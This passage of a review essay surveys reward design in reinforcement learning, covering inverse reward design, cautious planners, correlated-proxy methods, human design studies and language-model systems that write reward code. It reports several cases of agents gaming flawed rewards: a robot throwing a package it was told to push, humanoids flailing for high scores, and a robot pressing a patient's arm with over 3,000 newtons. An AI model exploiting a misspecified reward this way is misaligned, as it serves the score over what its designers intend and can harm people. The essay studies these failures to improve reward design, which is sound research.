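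Caution also depends on what the robot treats as certain. The detour looks safe in this example only because its penalty is fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the appendix to their 2017 paper. An option whose features are all zero scores zero under every possible reward, so a worst-case planner prefers it to any option that scores below zero under even one of them. But engineers usually choose a feature's zero point arbitrarily, so the researchers had to compare each option with a reference point. In their tests, the average features from the training environment worked best as that reference.

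Liampas measured how much reward a robot loses by being cautious, comparing planners that used the mean, the worst case, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Of the cautious rules, subtracting one times the variance worked best. With new features in each batch, it roughly halved the variance of the robot's reward while the robot was still very uncertain. But the robot also earned much less true reward during that period, sometimes staying near its starting point instead of heading for the goal. The loss disappeared at about the time the ordinary planner became optimal. Caution therefore reduced reward most during the period for which Liampas had added it. It may still be worthwhile where a mistake could destroy the robot, but these grids contained no such danger, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm caution prevents.

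### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Another form of caution limits how far the robot departs from behaviour that people already understand. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it matches the true reward under some familiar pattern of behaviour. Average speed, for example, is a good proxy for traffic flow as long as people drive normally. Inverse reward design has a similar premise, but it relies on a training environment instead of typical behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues' method penalises a policy for reaching situations that the familiar behaviour rarely reaches. They tested it in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language model training, which are far more realistic settings than a grid of gravel or lava, and it worked better than the usual penalty on differences between individual actions.

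Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and plan for the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their policies had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments. But the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in situations that the familiar behaviour never reaches, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad. Their guarantee therefore covers only policies that avoid such situations. A second version narrows the possible true rewards by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Ratner and colleagues made a similar assumption, and both assumptions fail if the features leave out something important.

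### If the proxy says nothing about the environment

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that, once the true reward is fixed, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent finally acts. This can be reconciled with inverse reward design, in which the proxy depends on the environment where the designer tested it. That dependence is why the robot can learn from knowing the test environment. For example, a reward tuned in one kitchen can depend on that kitchen and still carry no information about the next one.

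Under their assumption, Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. The bound grows as individual outcomes become harder to achieve, because the designer must then identify many acceptable alternatives. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

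Inferring a reward from several proxies wouldn't avoid the bound, since the posterior mean is itself a proxy and contains no more information than the designer supplied. But the main theorem relies on the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. With a reward built from a few features, the value of one outcome does reveal something about others, because a single weight on distance to people applies to every room. The researchers also analyse a case in which similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the requirement would probably remain very large.

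They suggest limiting the agent's capabilities or letting it keep learning what people want while it acts. Liampas's batches are a small example of the second approach, since the robot keeps asking questions as it meets new environments. Independent design, as Ratner and colleagues tested it, ends when the designer has written the last proxy.

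## Do better tools, or language models, make rewards easier to get right?

Ratner and colleagues started from the premise that people find it hard to tune one reward by hand. Some of the best evidence for this comes from self-driving cars. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive and examined ten of them closely, typically by writing to the researchers. All eight teams that explained how they had arrived at their reward had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of features, trained a car with it, and changed the weights or features until the car drove acceptably.

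The resulting rewards had serious flaws. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could make the comparison for nine rewards, and seven gave the crash a higher score. They then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward favoured leaving it parked, by solving this equation for p, the share of trips that must succeed:

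score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

For example, if a successful trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, then p is 5/6. That reward favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and the strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

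Engineers may keep the crash penalty low during training because a car that drives badly and is penalized heavily for crashing may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers could start from a better driver, or raise the penalty gradually as the car improves. If they just keep it low, the penalty suits the learning algorithm and no longer describes good driving.

### Thirty practitioners and a reward with four numbers

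In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people from four US research universities design a reward. Most were PhD students, but anyone who had taken an in-depth course on reinforcement learning could qualify. The task, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of 200 time steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

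Within an hour, participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and chose a learning algorithm and its settings. The best behaviour under the reward was also the best behaviour for the task for 83% of participants when the food and water were in adjacent corners and easy to reach, but for only 47% when they were as far apart as possible. One participant gave the agent 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. This reward worked when the walk to the food was short, but when it was long, the agent scored more by staying at the water and going hungry.

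Booth and colleagues cite the 2018 paper and argue that such failures support treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. They also see a stronger case for tools like He and Dragan's, which show designers where a reward fails. Some participants may never have seen a difficult layout, because the program chose a layout at random for each training run. Four of the 12 layouts have food and water in opposite corners, so someone who trained only the required three agents had about a 30% chance of seeing none of those four.

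The participants' reasoning is less encouraging for inverse reward design. Most of them (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, which can lead an agent to settle for a mediocre state it can occupy indefinitely. Inverse reward design assumes that designers choose a reward for the behaviour it produces, with random errors. A designer who ranks states instead may make the same mistake in every environment. Booth and colleagues suggest extending inverse reward design to account for such systematic errors.

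### Fitting an algorithm too closely

A reward can work in too few environments, such as only those where the food is near the water. It can also fit one learning algorithm too closely, so that an agent learns well with that algorithm but badly with another in the same environment. Independent design addresses only the first problem.

To test how much a reward's success depends on the learning algorithm, Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. They then changed one setting of the algorithm, ranked the rewards again and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.5 gave a tau of 0.04. Some of this change is expected, because the discount factor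 also affects which behaviour scores highest. But changing the learning rate, which has no such effect, gave a tau of only 0.11. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

Booth and colleagues also looked at the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, and report that 15 of them (68%) overfitted their reward to an algorithm. The researchers reran each person's rewards with three standard algorithms and counted a case of overfitting if an earlier reward beat the final one with any of the three. The required margin was small, equivalent to four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode. The test shows that people often abandoned a reward that would have worked better with a different algorithm or settings. It can't show that the final reward was better suited to the algorithm and settings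 the participant had chosen, because it left those out.

This matters for inverse reward design because the robot has to work out what behaviour each proxy produces. Ratner and colleagues assumed the robot finds the best path under the proxy. If a designer tuned the proxy to help a particular algorithm learn, the robot may mistake those adjustments for the designer's preferences. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that helps the agent learn it.

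### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

Designers usually judge a reward by training an agent and watching it, which is slow and ties the reward to one algorithm. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a check that needs no training, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some recorded behaviours, and the coefficient measures how closely the reward's scores reproduce that ranking:

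coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The measure is a version of Kendall's tau, so 1 means full agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

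The driving scores used above were 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4 points, so the reward ranks this risky driving above staying parked. A person would probably reverse those two. The four options form six pairs, and the two rankings match on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on Hungry-Thirsty. In each round, participants saw two rewards and picked the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 behaviours. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. They rated their workload on a seven-point scale at 3.19 with only the rewards, 1.96 with the coefficient, and 1.83 with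 the chart as well. They also took 40–50% less time on average, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison excluded the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

The study made the choice easier than it would be in practice. Muslimani and colleagues generated the ranking from the same measure of success that they later used to judge the agents, instead of getting it from a human expert. Participants could therefore do well by picking the reward with the higher coefficient, and they didn't have to write a reward themselves.

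Muslimani, Du and colleagues addressed both points in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026). They asked another 11 practitioners to tune eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. Everyone could see how their current reward scored both clips in a pair. Six also received the coefficient, a single number summarising how well their reward's scores agreed with the expert's choices.

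Agents trained with the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test runs for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it (p = .042). In the group without it, one person's agents landed 99% of the time and the other four people's never landed. In the group with it, three people's agents landed at least 99% of the time. Workload was about 30% lower with the coefficient (2.81 against 4.07), but tuning was still laborious, averaging 44 rounds with the coefficient and 50 without it.

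A higher coefficient didn't guarantee a better agent. One participant's reward had a coefficient of 0.62 and its agents always landed on the pad, while another's had 0.68 and its agents never did. A third participant rewarded only safe landings. This reward reached 0.73, but its agents landed only 17% of the time, plausibly because they rarely landed safely early in training and so had little to learn from. The coefficient measures whether a reward prefers the right behaviour among the recorded examples, not how easily an agent can learn from that reward or what the agent will do in situations the examples don't cover.

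Muslimani and colleagues also had a program fit the eight weights directly to the expert's 148 choices. Agents trained with those weights landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as those of participants who had the coefficient. Agents trained with Lunar Lander's built-in reward landed there 100% of the time, as did those of two participants who had the coefficient. The average in both groups of participants was lower.

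### Choosing the features as well as the weights

In these studies, as in the 2018 ones, the researchers gave participants a list of features to start with. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes how a designer could produce such a list. The designer writes down the aims of a task and keeps asking why each one matters. For example, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both matter because they save time, which the designer can measure as trip duration.

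The next step removes redundant measurements. The designer draws a diagram showing which quantities cause which. A quantity needs no separate term if the reward already accounts for all its direct causes. An algorithm then finds the cheapest set of measurements that accounts for everything the designer cares about.

The method sets the weights from a person's choices between pairs of hypothetical outcomes, such as a faster trip and a cheaper one. Each choice rules out every set of weights that would have led to the opposite choice, and the method selects pairs that cut the remaining possibilities roughly in half. The number of choices needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

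Shi and Knox prove results about the algorithms but report no experiments, with people or in simulation. The weight-fitting step relies on accurate answers, because one mistaken choice permanently rules out the true weights, whereas in the 2018 method a mistake only makes them less probable. The first step might have helped the designer in the lava example, but only if asking why each aim matters had made them think of lava.

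### Language models that write reward code

Language models can take over the whole cycle of writing, testing and revising a reward. Later systems have followed the design of Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model reads a description of the task and writes several candidate rewards as computer code. The system trains an agent with each one, keeps the reward that produced the best agent, and gives the model statistics on how the value of each part of that reward changed during training. The model then writes new candidates. In one run on a button-pressing task, agents trained with the eight initial rewards had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

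Statistics like these can't show how the robot achieved its score. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked Eureka for a humanoid robot that gently pushes a package to a target, and it produced one that threw the package. Their system, Reward Design Agent, splits the instruction into subtasks: walk to the package, stand behind it, make contact and push. The reward is a weighted sum with one term per subtask. After each round of training, a model that can interpret video gives every subtask a score from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. The system uses this feedback to revise both the subtasks and the code.

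Lee and colleagues tested the system on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. On the humanoid tasks, it succeeded about as often as Eureka and followed the instructions more closely. But a language model judged from video how well the robots followed instructions, as it did in the design process, so the evaluation may miss the same errors.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods, including both of these, on a benchmark called BIRD. REvolve led on three of the four groups of tasks, and no other method consistently beat the rest. Further rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the generated rewards were weighted sums and the language models mainly adjusted the weights in later rounds, much as people do by hand.

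The BIRD researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the agent that scored highest during training, instead of the last one
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- selecting rewards by how often the agent succeeded at the task
- showing the model its previous four turns

They then tried 24 modifications of Reward Design Agent on four tasks. The best one outperformed the original across 21 tasks, and a variant that selected rewards using the benchmark's score outperformed every earlier method they tested. Both results held when the researchers excluded the tasks used in development.

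### High scores for strange behaviour

A high benchmark score didn't mean that a robot moved as intended. In HumanoidBench, one of the four groups of tasks, each task has a reference reward that people wrote and the language model doesn't see. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Robots that were supposed to walk or crawl flailed instead. In a different group of tasks, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

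Only two people rated the behaviour, and both had co-written the paper. Their ratings correlated less for naturalness (0.54) than for whether the robot had completed the task (0.83), although nearly all their naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were zero. A second test relies less on their judgement. The researchers wrote two simple programs, one that made the robot hop facing backwards and one that made it rock in place, and both earned a comparable reference reward. The rewards that people wrote are therefore at least partly at fault, which is further evidence for the 2018 premise.

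The ratings also cast doubt on using video to judge humanoid robots. Raters' judgments of success correlated fairly well with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks (0.78), but only weakly on HumanoidBench (0.26). The researchers suspect that a model watching the same video would struggle too, since speed and contact force are hard to see. Lee and colleagues used different HumanoidBench tasks, so this doesn't directly contradict their results.

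### Dividing by subtask and dividing by environment

Researchers mostly test these systems' rewards in the environments they were written for. Lee and colleagues define their problem as finding a reward for one instruction in one environment, and score the robot's behaviour there. BIRD's transfer test measured whether a recipe for writing rewards works on new tasks, with the language model writing a new reward for each one.

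The racing game Gran Turismo 7 provided a partial exception. Muslimani, Du and colleagues fitted a reward to recordings of 19 cars, then used it to train an agent to drive all 552 cars in the game. The agent averaged 271 seconds a lap, compared with 276 under the default reward. But they fitted only one weight, for progress along the track, and all the driving was on one circuit.

None of the methods in this section writes a separate reward for each environment and infers a common one from them. Reward Design Agent divides the task into subtasks instead, but the terms for walking, standing, touching and pushing all go into one reward, and their weights still have to be balanced. If reaching the target counts for too much, the robot may throw the package. With independent design, the designer would write a complete reward for each setting, perhaps one with a light package on a clear floor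 and another with a heavy package near a wall, and the balance would be inferred from both rewards.

A language model could write a separate reward for each environment, but combining those rewards would be difficult. The 2018 inference method needs them all to use the same features, whereas language models create their own terms when they write reward code. With reinforcement learning, combining the rewards would also take many extra training runs. A model that misinterprets an instruction may repeat the mistake in every environment.
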